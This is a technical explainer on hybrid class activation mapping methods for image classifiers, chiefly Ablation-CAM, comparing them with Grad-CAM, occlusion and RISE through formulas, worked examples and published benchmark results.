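# Ablation-CAM and other hybrids of class activation mapping and perturbation: how they work and where they fail

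## Class activation maps, perturbation methods and why they were combined

Ablation-CAM explains an image classifier's output for a particular picture. Given a photograph and a class such as "tiger cat", it produces a heat map that is bright where the picture contributed to the network's score for that class. It is a class activation mapping (CAM) method, which means it builds the heat map from values the network already computes when classifying the picture. To decide how much each value should count, Ablation-CAM removes some of them, runs the network again and measures how far the score falls. This kind of removal is an older technique, usually called perturbation. Score-CAM, Recipro-CAM and several other methods also combine CAM with perturbation, and all of them can be called "hybrid CAM" methods.

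### What a convolutional network computes

A convolutional network passes an image, as a grid of pixel values, through a stack of layers. Each convolutional layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of numbers learned in training. The layer slides each filter over its input, multiplying and adding at each position, which gives a high value wherever the local pattern matches the filter. An operation called ReLU, defined as ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), then sets negative values to zero. Many layers also pool, keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the grid. The grid of values that one filter produces for a given image is called a feature map, and a layer has as many feature maps, or channels, as it has filters.

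Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, studied a typical convolutional network that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. Its first layer has 96 filters and produces, after pooling, 96 feature maps of 55 by 55 values. Its last convolutional layer has 256 feature maps of only 6 by 6. To find out what the feature maps respond to, Zeiler and Fergus collected the images that activated each one most strongly. Second-layer maps respond to corners and coloured edges, third-layer maps to textures such as mesh or printed text, fourth-layer maps to features such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and fifth-layer maps to whole objects in many poses. One fifth-layer map responded to the grass behind the objects rather than to the objects themselves.

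So a late feature map is roughly a detector for some visual pattern, with a coarse record of where the pattern occurs. It does not belong to a class. A grass detector may raise the score for "cow" and do nothing for "keyboard", and that depends on the head, meaning all the layers between the chosen feature maps and the class score. The head produces one class score $S_c$ for each class $c$, and a final step, softmax, turns the scores into confidences that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

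$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_{j} \exp(S_j)}$$

Every class score appears in the softmax denominator, so the confidence in "cat" can fall when the dog score rises, even if the cat score doesn't change.

### From feature maps to a heat map

Nearly all CAM methods share one formula:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Here $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map of the chosen layer, and $\alpha_k^c$ is its channel weight for class $c$, a single number that multiplies the whole map. The result $L^c$ is a grid the same size as the feature maps, which the software enlarges to the size of the image by interpolation and overlays in colour. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 papers on such methods in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* and found that most differ in how they estimate the weights, which layer they take the feature maps from, and how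 they evaluate the outcome.

The original method did not have to estimate anything. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, considered networks with a very simple head: average each feature map over all its $Z$ positions, then feed the averages into one linear layer. The class score is then (they set the bias term to zero)

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \Big(\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k\Big)$$

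where $w_k^c$ is the weight that the linear layer learned for feature map $k$ and class $c$. Swapping the order of the two sums is the whole trick. The expression in the large brackets is a value for each position, and the average of those values is exactly the class score. That grid is the class activation map, with $\alpha_k^c = w_k^c$ read straight from the classifier.

For example, suppose two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells have the values 4, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1, 1, and their weights are 2 and −1. Both feature maps average 1, so the class score is 2 − 1 = 1. The class activation map has the values 7, −1, −1, −1, which also average 1. Zhou and colleagues kept the negative values. Most later methods apply the ReLU, which leaves 7, 0, 0, 0. This map is easier to look at, but its average is 1.75 and no longer equals the score.

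Few networks had such a head at the time, so Zhou and colleagues had to modify the ones they studied. They replaced the fully connected layers of three well-known networks with averaging and a single linear layer, then retrained them on the 1.3 million images of the ImageNet competition. This raised VGGnet's error rate from 31.2 to 33.4 per cent. AlexNet's rose from 42.6 to 51.1 per cent, which they reduced by adding two convolutional layers. But the modified networks could locate objects without having been trained on bounding boxes. Drawing a box around the largest bright region of the best network's map gave a top-5 localisation error of 42.9 per cent on the competition's test set. Drawing several tight and loose boxes from the maps of the top three predicted classes reduced the error to 37.1 per cent, compared with 34.2 per cent for an AlexNet trained on bounding boxes.

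Retraining a network in order to explain it is unattractive, since the explanation then concerns a different network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for it by taking the weights from gradients. The gradient of the class score with respect to one value in a feature map is the rate at which the score changes when that value changes by a tiny amount. A single backward pass through the head yields the gradients for all positions of all feature maps at once, and Grad-CAM averages them over each map:

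$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

With the simple linear head, each of these gradients and their average equal $w_k^c / Z$. Grad-CAM then returns the CAM map divided by a constant, which disappears when the software rescales the colours. The formula still works with any other differentiable head, and requires one forward pass and a partial backward pass. The Grad-CAM paper also introduced the ReLU in the common formula. Removing it raised Grad-CAM's error in locating objects from 59.65 to 74.98 per cent, because the negative regions often belonged to other classes.

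### Where gradients mislead

The gradient fully describes a feature map's influence when the head is linear, but only the effect of small changes from the current activations when the head is nonlinear. For example, take $y = \sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid function. At $x = 10$ the output is 0.99995 and the slope is 0.000045, yet setting $x$ to zero lowers the output to 0.5. Because of this effect, called saturation, a method that weights $x$ by its slope assigns it almost no importance even though the output depends on it heavily.

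Grad-CAM uses the gradient of the class score before the softmax, so a flat softmax doesn't affect it, but layers inside the head can still make the gradient vanish. For example, a single ReLU unit is enough to build $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which for non-negative $x$ rises until $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ its gradient is zero, even though removing $x$ lowers the output from 1 to 0.

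Averaging the gradients causes a separate distortion by giving small patterns too little weight. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with three feature maps of 80 cells each, in which the relevant patterns cover 15, 4 and 2 cells. If the gradient is 1 on those cells and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The two small patterns fade from the heat map, although each of their cells matters as much as any cell of the large one. A second dog in the picture, seen from another angle, can disappear in this way. Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted one that counts only positive gradients, but it is still a gradient method and saturates as Grad-CAM does.

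In *Score-CAM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) compared Grad-CAM's weights directly with the effects of masking, under the heading "false confidence". They enlarged individual feature maps to the size of the input image, used each as a mask that kept only the region where the map was active, and recorded how much of the class score the masked image recovered. In their example, three feature maps had Grad-CAM weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021, and the one with the highest weight, which covered an animal's head, recovered the least. They suspected that vanishing gradients and the averaging of gradients caused the mismatch. However, the example is one image, and its measure of true importance is itself a perturbation, so it shows that gradients and perturbations disagree but not which is more accurate.

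### Removing parts of the image

The simplest perturbation method is occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image and at each position noted the network's confidence in the correct class. Where the confidence drops, the hidden region mattered:

$$O(u) = f(I) - f(I_{\setminus u})$$

with $f$ for the confidence, $I$ for the image and $I_{\setminus u}$ for the image with the square at position $u$. On a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, hiding the dog's face made the confidence in "pomeranian" collapse, and with the ball still in view the top prediction became "tennis ball". Another of their pictures contained several objects. The most active feature map in the fifth layer responded to human faces, while the confidence in the correct class depended on the dog. A strongly active feature map may thus be irrelevant to the class in question, which is why CAM methods cannot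 do without channel weights.

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the network, but it needs one forward pass for every position of the occluding square. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) moved a square 64 pixels wide in steps of 8 pixels across images 224 pixels wide. That makes (224 − 64)/8 + 1 = 21 positions in each direction and 441 passes. The size of the square must also be chosen. Selvaraju and colleagues tried six sizes between 10 and 90 pixels and judged 35 the best compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one.

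Covering parts of a picture with a single moving square can miss redundant evidence. If the picture contains two clues and either alone is enough for full confidence, hiding one does not change the confidence, because the other is still visible. The method therefore gives both clues an importance of zero.

RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, hides many regions at once. It draws a coarse grid of 7 by 7 cells and sets each cell to 1 (keep) or 0 (hide) with equal probability. It enlarges the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, then cuts out an image-sized piece at a random offset. The network classifies the image under this mask $M$, and the procedure repeats $N$ times. The importance of a pixel $\lambda$ is the average confidence over the masks that kept it:

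$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\big] \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies image and mask pixel by pixel. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out in a common notation for many such methods, this is simply the mean prediction when a given pixel is present. RISE subtracts nothing for the cases in which the pixel is absent, so even an irrelevant pixel gets a positive value and only differences across the map carry information. In the example of the two clues those differences do appear. A mask that keeps one clue always gives a confidence of 1. A mask that keeps some irrelevant spot gives 1 only if at least one clue also survives, which happens three times in four, so the spot averages 0.75. RISE thus ranks both clues above the background, where occlusion ranks them level with it.

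The method takes considerable computation. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for the network VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, and still found some maps noisy, especially where objects varied in size. They chose the coarse grid because it keeps the number of possible masks manageable, and because hiding pixels independently of one another can disrupt a network's confidence much as adversarial noise does. LIME, another such method, switches patches of similar pixels on and off at random and fits a linear model to the network's responses, using the coefficients to measure each patch's importance.

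### Four scores for judging a heat map

Researchers also usually grade heat maps, including those from CAM methods, by hiding pixels and measuring how the network's confidence changes. Comparing a heat map with a human-drawn box measures localisation rather than faithfulness to what the network used. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a network may recognise a car partly by the road, in which case a heat map that correctly marked the road would score worse against a box around the car.

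Chattopadhyay and colleagues introduced two scores that test whether the highlighted part of the image is enough by itself. They multiply the image by its heat map, so that dark regions of the map black out the picture, and run the network on the product. Let $Y_i$ be the confidence in the class for the full image $i$ and $O_i$ the confidence for the masked one. Over $N$ images,

$$\text{Average Drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\, Y_i - O_i)}{Y_i}, \qquad \text{Increase in Confidence} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[Y_i < O_i]$$

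where the symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A low Average Drop is good and a high Increase in Confidence is good. Take three images whose confidences go from 0.8 to 0.4, from 0.9 to 0.72 and from 0.5 to 0.6. The drops are 50, 20 and 0 per cent, so the Average Drop is 23.3 per cent. One image in three gained confidence, so the Increase in Confidence is 33.3 per cent.

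Details of the masking affect Average Drop scores. Using VGG-16 on ImageNet, Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured an Average Drop of 46.56 per cent for Grad-CAM and 36.84 per cent for Grad-CAM++. Wang and colleagues used the same network and dataset but blanked out half of the pixels in each image, and measured 47.8 per cent for Grad-CAM and 45.5 per cent for Grad-CAM++.

Deletion and insertion, which Petsiuk and colleagues proposed, use only the order in which the heat map ranks the pixels. Deletion sets pixels to zero in steps, most important first, and records the confidence after each step. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the sharp pixels in the same order. With $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_n$ for the successive confidences, either score is the area under the curve:

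$$\text{Area} = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h_{i-1} + h_i\big)$$

If the confidence under deletion goes from 0.9 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 in four steps, the area under the curve is 0.30. A low area is good because it means the map ranked the decisive pixels first. If the confidence under insertion goes from 0.1 to 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the area is 0.675, and a high area is good.

Petsiuk and colleagues compared four methods in this way for ResNet50 on ImageNet. The number of network runs in the table follows from their settings.

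| Method | Network runs per image | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, 1 partial backward | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Occlusion | 441 | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 8,000 | 0.108 | 0.727 |

RISE does best on both scores, but its margin over Grad-CAM is modest given that it needs several thousand times as many runs. Occlusion does worse than Grad-CAM. The deletion score also somewhat favors RISE, because both darken pixels to zero. The scores are also easy to fool. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) reports an Average Drop near zero for Fake-CAM, a deliberately uninformative map.

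### The weaknesses of each parent

CAM methods have four known weaknesses.

- Their maps are coarse. A grid of 14 by 14 cells over an image of 224 by 224 pixels has one value for every 16 by 16 pixels, and some networks end in a grid of 7 by 7. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM as the starting point for outlining objects, bicycles were too thin to register.
- One weight multiplies a whole feature map. That is exactly right when the head averages over positions. A head with fully connected layers can treat the same pattern differently in different places, and a single number cannot express this. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, devised a test for the resulting error, with images in which some regions cannot affect the score.
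- The result depends on the layer. Selvaraju and colleagues found that localisation grew steadily worse as they moved Grad-CAM to earlier layers. At the usual last layer, on the other hand, the map explains only the head and leaves out most of the network, which Rao and colleagues regard as a much easier task than explaining all of it.
- The gradients that supply the weights saturate and can be noisy.

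The four weaknesses of perturbation methods are of another sort.

- They are slow, with hundreds or thousands of forward passes for one image.
- They feed the network off-distribution inputs, pictures unlike any in its training, and its reaction to them may reveal little about the original picture. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background may look like a balloon to the classifier.
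- They need a baseline, something to put in place of what they remove, and no choice is neutral. Black or grey patches bring in sharp edges. Blur avoids the edges, but a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings, so that the patch is hardly gone. Petsiuk and colleagues ended up with blur for insertion and a constant value for deletion.
- They miss evidence when features back each other up and the method removes them one at a time, as in the case of the two clues.

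Saturation and backup are closely related. In the function $\min(a + b, 1)$ with $a = b = 1$, both gradients are zero, and removing either input also leaves the output at 1. Only removing both together shows that the output depends on them. Removing features one at a time therefore works when one feature alone has pushed the output onto the flat part of the curve, but fails, as the gradient does, when several features have done so jointly.

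### Putting the two together

Even the developers of gradient methods tended to trust perturbation more. To test whether Grad-CAM was faithful, Selvaraju and colleagues took occlusion maps as the reference and computed the rank correlation with them over 2,510 images, where 1 would mean the same ranking of regions. Grad-CAM reached 0.254 and the original CAM 0.208. Of the methods they compared, only a sharpened variant of Grad-CAM scored higher, at 0.261. Grad-CAM takes less computation than occlusion, but the two agree rather weakly. If occlusion is the standard, it makes sense to use it in computing the map.

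Feature maps make it practical to measure importance by removal. Occlusion and RISE treat the network as a black box, so they have to try arbitrary squares and random grids. A CAM method can use the feature maps as candidates, each with its own shape and position, and needs only a weight for each. Measuring these weights by removal takes about one forward pass per feature map, or about 256 for the last convolutional layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network, compared with the thousands that RISE needs. The calculation uses no gradients, which avoids the problem of vanishing gradients and also helps in practice. *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (Pham, 2023) notes that gradient methods are hard to use once developers have converted a network to a deployment format such as ONNX.

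Two groups combined class activation mapping with perturbation at almost the same time, but they removed different things. In *Ablation-CAM*, Desai and Ramaswamy (2020) switch off feature maps inside the network and weight each one by its effect on the class score. Wang and colleagues instead use each feature map as a mask on the input image, and they describe their method, Score-CAM, as a bridge between perturbation-based and CAM-based methods.

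The question is which of the eight weaknesses these hybrids keep, which they lose, and whether they add any of their own. Part of the answer follows from their common formula. A hybrid still adds up whole feature maps, each multiplied by a single weight, so better weights cannot make its map finer or let it treat two positions in the same feature map differently. A method that removes something must also put something in its place, so hybrids still have the baseline problem. But whether weights from removal are more faithful than weights from gradients, and by enough to justify several hundred extra runs of the network, depends on how real networks respond when a feature map is set to zero or most of an image is darkened.

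## Ablation-CAM: weighting feature maps by removing them

Desai and Ramaswamy apply Ablation-CAM to the last convolutional layer, whose feature maps $A^1, \dots, A^K$ feed the head. The procedure is short.

1. Run the image through the network once, and store the feature maps and the class score $y$.
2. Set every value of one feature map $A^k$ to zero, leave the other feature maps alone, and run the head again. The result is a new class score $y_k$.
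3. Take the fraction of the score that disappeared as the channel weight:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{y - y_k}{y}$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every feature map.
5. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add them up, apply the ReLU and enlarge the result to the size of the image.

If the class score is 10 and falls to 8 without a certain feature map, that map gets a weight of 0.2. If the score rises to 11 instead, the weight is −0.1, and the map lowers the heatmap's values in the places where it is active. VGG-16 has 512 feature maps in its last convolutional layer, so an explanation takes one full pass and 512 runs of the head.

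Zero is a natural baseline because a ReLU outputs zero when its filter detects nothing. Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, add that a feature map full of zeros contributes nothing to the heat map, so zero means absence in both the network and the heat map.

The procedure works with any numerical output, not just a class score. Desai and Ramaswamy also tried it on a captioning model, in which a convolutional network encodes the picture and a recurrent network writes a sentence about it. For the caption "Dog is running across the beach", they computed separate heat maps for the words "dog" and "beach". They found both easier to interpret than Grad-CAM's, but this comparison covers only one picture.

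### The slope that the method approximates

Desai and Ramaswamy arrive at the weight by way of a slope. Hold all feature maps but one fixed, and treat the class score as a function of the remaining one. The gradient is the slope of this function at the current activations. Ablation supplies a second point on the curve, where the feature map is zero, and the straight line between the two points has an "effective slope" of

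$$\frac{y - y_k}{\lVert A^k \rVert}$$

where $\lVert A^k \rVert$ is a norm, a single number for the overall size of the feature map. The saturated function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ has a gradient of zero at $x = 2$, but an effective slope of 1/2.

They then divide by the class score instead of the norm. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, describe this as roughly setting the norm equal to the score. But the norm increases with how strongly a feature map is active, while the class score is the same for every map. Dividing by the class score therefore leaves the weights in the same proportions as the raw drops $y - y_k$, and the method no longer measures a slope.

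The formula uses class scores, not confidences, because a confidence also depends on the other classes. Suppose a network gives "cat" and "dog" a score of 4 each, and one feature map adds 3 to the dog score and nothing to the cat score. Removing that map lowers the dog score to 1 and leaves the cat score unchanged, but the confidence in "cat" rises from 0.5 to 0.95. A weight computed from confidences would be about −0.9. That weight could help explain why the image is classified as a cat and not a dog, but it is a poor measure of how much the map contributes to the cat score.

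### With a linear head, activation strength counts twice

A head that consists of average pooling and one linear layer makes a good test, because CAM then gives the exact contribution of every position to the class score. What Ablation-CAM gives in this case follows from the definitions. Write $m_k$ for the mean of feature map $A^k$, $w_k$ for the weight that the linear layer learned for it and $b$ for the bias. The class score is

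$$y = \sum_k w_k m_k + b$$

Setting $A^k$ to zero removes one term from the sum, so the drop is exactly $y - y_k = w_k m_k$. The channel weight is this drop divided by $y$, and the map before the ReLU is

$$\frac{1}{y}\sum_k w_k\, m_k\, A_{ij}^k$$

Ablation-CAM has $w_k m_k$ where CAM has $w_k$, so the strength of a feature map counts twice, through its values $A_{ij}^k$ and again through its mean $m_k$. Grad-CAM doesn't have this problem, because with such a head its weights are CAM's divided by $Z$, the number of cells.

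Take two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells, with $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 2$ and no bias:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The means are 2 and 0.75, and the class score is $1 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 0.75 = 3.5$. The CAM map has the value 8 in the first cell and 2 in each of the others. Dividing these values by the number of cells, four, gives contributions of 2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to the class score. So the first cell contributes four times as much to the score as any other.

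Removing $A^1$ lowers the score by 2, and removing $A^2$ lowers it by 1.5. Ablation-CAM's weights are therefore 2/3.5 = 0.571 and 1.5/3.5 = 0.429. Its map has 4.57 in the first cell and 0.43 in the others, so the first cell looks about 10.7 times as important as each of the others. The drops are correct, but multiplying them by the feature maps introduces an error because the drops already include the maps' strength.

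The heat map therefore depends on the scale of each feature map, which can change without affecting the network's output. In a ReLU network, doubling a filter and its bias doubles all the values of its feature map, and halving the weights applied to that map then keeps the scores the same for every image. If we do this to $A^1$ in the example, its active cell holds 16 and $w_1$ is 0.5. The class score is still 3.5, the drops are still 2 and 1.5, and CAM still gives a ratio of 4, but Ablation-CAM's ratio doubles to 21.3. Fu and colleagues consider it desirable for two networks with identical outputs to receive identical explanations. The formula with the class score in the denominator does not guarantee this, even when the networks differ only in scale.

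Putting the norm back repairs both faults, provided it is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values. For a feature map without negative values the L1 norm is $Z m_k$, so

$$\frac{y - y_k}{\lVert A^k \rVert_1} = \frac{w_k m_k}{Z m_k} = \frac{w_k}{Z}$$

which is CAM's weight divided by a constant. In the example the weights become 2/8 = 0.25 and 1.5/3 = 0.5, and the map has 2 in the first cell and 0.5 in the others. The ratio is 4 again, and the cells add up to the class score. The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, would not do. It is 8 for $A^1$ but only 1.73 for $A^2$, and the ratio comes out at 2.3, because the L2 norm is relatively small for activity spread over many cells.

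Fu and colleagues give the same proof for the L1 version and conclude that CAM, Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM coincide on networks with average pooling and a linear classifier. This is true of the version they define, but not of the weight in the original method. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) and Jung and Oh both restate the original weight with the class score in the denominator.

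### Negative class scores turn the map inside out

Every channel weight is divided by the same class score $y$, so rescaling the colours cancels the magnitude of $y$ but not its sign. If $y$ is negative, removing a feature map that supports the class still lowers the score, but dividing that positive drop by $y$ gives a negative weight. Feature maps that count against the class get positive weights. The ReLU then removes the evidence for the class and keeps the evidence against it.

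Adding a bias of −5 to the example lowers the class score to −1.5. Without $A^1$ the score is −3.5, so the weight of $A^1$ is 2/(−1.5) = −1.33, and the weight of $A^2$ is 1.5/(−1.5) = −1. Both feature maps still raise the score, but their weighted sum is negative in every cell, so the heat map is blank. A third feature map that lowered the score would be the only one highlighted. CAM and Grad-CAM give the same heat maps with or without the bias.

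For a network that ends in a softmax, the sign of a class score is meaningless. Subtracting 100 from all the scores leaves every confidence unchanged, but would make positive scores below 100 negative and so invert their Ablation-CAM maps. For a network that applies a separate sigmoid to each class, a negative score means a confidence below one half, so the maps are inverted for exactly those classes that the network considers absent. Experiments that explain the top prediction seldom run into this problem, because the highest of a thousand class scores is usually positive. It is a real risk when someone asks why the network did not detect a dog, or wants a map for the fifth-ranked class. Dividing by $|y|$ instead of $y$, or not dividing at all, would prevent it.

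Public code doesn't take that way out. *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, a package that collects many such methods, subtracts the new score from the original one and divides by the original one, without checking its sign. *Ablation CAM Reproduction*, a smaller project on GitHub, avoids negative numbers in another way, by converting the scores to confidences first, with softmax as the default. Confidences are always positive, so the signs stay right. But the other classes now influence the weights, and saturation comes back in a new form. When the confidence is close to 1, the loss of a feature map that contributes $d$ to the class score lowers a sigmoid output by approximately

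$$\sigma(y) - \sigma(y - d) \approx e^{-y}\,(e^{d} - 1)$$

as long as $y - d$ is still well above zero. The same holds for softmax if the removal changes only this one class score. The factor $e^{-y}$ is common to all feature maps and disappears in the rescaling, but $e^d - 1$ does not. Contributions of 1, 2 and 4 receive weights in the proportion 1 to 3.7 to 31, so a few feature maps take over the whole heat map.

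The PyTorch package also differs from the paper in how it ablates feature maps. Its *ablation layer* module sets a feature map to zero only if the smallest value in the layer is zero, as it normally is after a ReLU. If the layer also produces negative values, the module fills the feature map with the smallest value minus ten million, a deviation documented in a code comment. This is no longer removal in any ordinary sense, because with a linear head the drop is approximately ten million times $w_k$ and the feature map's own activity hardly affects it.

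The code also recomputes the smallest value for each feature map in a batch, after writing the previous huge negative number into the same array. The second feature map is set to minus 20 million, the third to minus 30 million and so on, up to minus 320 million at the default batch size of 32. With a linear head, the weights grow by the same factors, so a feature map can count up to 32 times as much as another only because of its place in the batch. Anyone who applies this code to a network without a final ReLU should check the maps against another implementation.

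### The original comparison with Grad-CAM

Desai and Ramaswamy measured Average Drop on the ImageNet validation set. They kept the 20 per cent of pixels that were brightest in each heat map, blanked out the rest and recorded the relative loss of confidence. They kept the same number of pixels for both methods because a map that highlights more of the picture would otherwise preserve more of the evidence. In a supplement, they also tested larger shares of pixels and two more networks.

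| Network | Head | Pixels kept | Ablation-CAM | Grad-CAM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | three fully connected layers | 20% | 41.52 | 45.15 | 3.63 |
| VGG-16 | three fully connected layers | 30% | 38.85 | 43.36 | 4.51 |
| VGG-16 | three fully connected layers | 50% | 34.45 | 40.28 | 5.83 |
| AlexNet | three fully connected layers | 20% | 76.38 | 80.65 | 4.27 |
| AlexNet | three fully connected layers | 50% | 76.62 | 80.42 | 3.80 |
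| Inception-v3 | linear | 20% | 23.91 | 24.24 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50 | linear | 20% | 31.01 | 31.70 | 0.69 |

(Average Drop in per cent; lower is better.)

Ablation-CAM does better than Grad-CAM in every comparison, by about four to six percentage points for the two networks with fully connected heads and by less than one point for the two with linear heads. The class scores follow the same pattern as the confidences. On VGG-16 with 30 per cent of the pixels, the average drop in the score is 26.55 per cent for Ablation-CAM and 32.34 per cent for Grad-CAM. Ablation-CAM has the smaller loss of confidence on 48.9 per cent of images and Grad-CAM on 32.8 per cent, and the two tie on the rest. The supplement reports that Ablation-CAM also does better than Grad-CAM++.

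Oddly, AlexNet loses more than three quarters of its confidence whether it is given a fifth of the picture or half of it. Desai and Ramaswamy attribute this to AlexNet generalising less well. But with an Average Drop near 80 per cent, the score may depend more on how AlexNet responds to blanked-out pictures than on which pixels the two methods chose.

That the lead almost vanishes with linear heads is what one would expect, since the gradient is already exact there and removal has nothing to correct. They say as much themselves about ResNet-50. However, the small lead that remains needs an explanation. By the derivation above, the two methods differ on ResNet-50 only in the factor $m_k$, by which Ablation-CAM counts strength a second time. Grad-CAM's map is the exact breakdown of the class score over the positions of the last layer, and Ablation-CAM's is a distortion of it. Yet the distorted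 map has the slightly better Average Drop, and it wins 40.1 per cent of the images against 34.8. (On Increase in Confidence it is slightly worse, 29.70 per cent against 29.93.)

The breakdown is exact only for the head, while Average Drop tests the whole network on a masked image, so the two don't contradict each other. But a half-point advantage in Average Drop evidently can't show that one method's weights are more faithful than another's.

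### Is saturation the reason for the gain?

The main argument for Ablation-CAM is that saturated gradients can mislead Grad-CAM, and Desai and Ramaswamy looked for images where this happens. They used a VGG-16 with sigmoid outputs and chose images from PASCAL VOC, which often show several kinds of object, for which an output was saturated, meaning that the sigmoid was practically at 1. In their examples, such as a person with a bottle or a horse with a rider, Grad-CAM's map for one class extends onto the other object, while Ablation-CAM's stays on the right one.

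The demonstration is weaker than it looks. Grad-CAM normally differentiates the class score, not the sigmoid of it, so a flat sigmoid would not come into play. And even for someone who does differentiate the sigmoid, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial\, \sigma(S_c)}{\partial A_{ij}^k} = \sigma'(S_c)\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

The factor $\sigma'(S_c)$ is the same for every position of every feature map, so it only makes the whole heat map fainter, and rescaling the colours undoes that. A saturated sigmoid at the output can therefore spoil a Grad-CAM map only through rounding, when the computer stores the output as exactly 1 and the gradient as exactly 0. If Grad-CAM's maps are worse for these pictures for another reason, the cause must be deeper in the head or in the averaging of the gradients.

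Fu and colleagues supply numbers that help to separate these two. They propose a method of their own, XGrad-CAM, which takes gradients like Grad-CAM but gives each position a share in the average according to how active it is:

$$\alpha_k = \sum_{i,j} \frac{A_{ij}^k}{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k}\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

Multiplying the feature map by this weight and summing over the cells gives the sum of activation times gradient. This is the drop in class score that removing the feature map would cause if the score were linear in the map's activations. The gap between XGrad-CAM's predictions and the true drops therefore measures how far the head departs from linearity between the current activations and zero.

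They computed this gap for VGG-16 on the ImageNet validation set. For each image, they removed each feature map of the last layer in turn, summed the absolute errors in the predicted drops, and divided by the sum of the absolute actual drops. The error is 0.085 for XGrad-CAM and 0.313 for Grad-CAM. Gradients therefore predict the effect of removal quite well at this layer if they are averaged sensibly. Most of Grad-CAM's disagreement with ablation comes from its plain average, which weights inactive positions as much as active ones, and only a small part comes from saturation or other curvature.

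This result holds for the last layer of one network. In shallower layers, the terms that Fu and colleagues neglect in deriving XGrad-CAM become large, and removal may be more useful there. The result also doesn't cover feature maps that can substitute for one another, because the benchmark itself removes only one feature map at a time.

### Later tests by others

If gradients do nearly as well as removal on VGG-16, a method like XGrad-CAM should score about as well as Ablation-CAM. This can be checked against Jung and Oh's experiments. They used VGG-16 networks trained on ImageNet, PASCAL VOC and COCO (another dataset of everyday scenes), with 1,000 random images from each dataset, and computed Ablation-CAM with the original formula. They multiplied each image by its heat map instead of keeping a fixed share of the pixels.

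| Measure | Grad-CAM | XGrad-CAM | Ablation-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Drop, ImageNet (lower is better) | 31.89 | 31.36 | 29.41 |
| Average Drop, PASCAL VOC | 30.73 | 30.04 | 25.49 |
| Average Drop, COCO | 30.74 | 29.92 | 23.99 |
| Insertion, ImageNet (higher is better) | 0.4427 | 0.4457 | 0.4685 |
| Deletion, ImageNet (lower is better) | 0.0891 | 0.0883 | 0.0873 |
| Share of the heat map inside the object's box, ImageNet (higher is better) | 47.76% | 47.91% | 51.87% |

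Ablation-CAM beats Grad-CAM on every measure in Jung and Oh's comparison. They were presenting a rival method and had no reason to favour Ablation-CAM, so their results are the best independent support for the original finding. The margin is smallest in deletion, which depends only on the order of the pixels. Jung and Oh warn that scores based on multiplying the image by the heat map favour maps with large values, so part of Ablation-CAM's lead in Average Drop could come from larger values in its maps. The insertion score does not have this defect, and Ablation-CAM leads there too.

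The middle column is more surprising because XGrad-CAM is hardly better than Grad-CAM, although on VGG-16 its weights come close to the effective slope that Ablation-CAM started from. Unlike Ablation-CAM, XGrad-CAM does not multiply by activation strength a second time. Plausibly, much of Ablation-CAM's advantage comes from this extra factor and not from removing feature maps as such. Multiplying by the mean activation reduces the influence of the many feature maps that are barely active, which may leave a cleaner picture of the main object.

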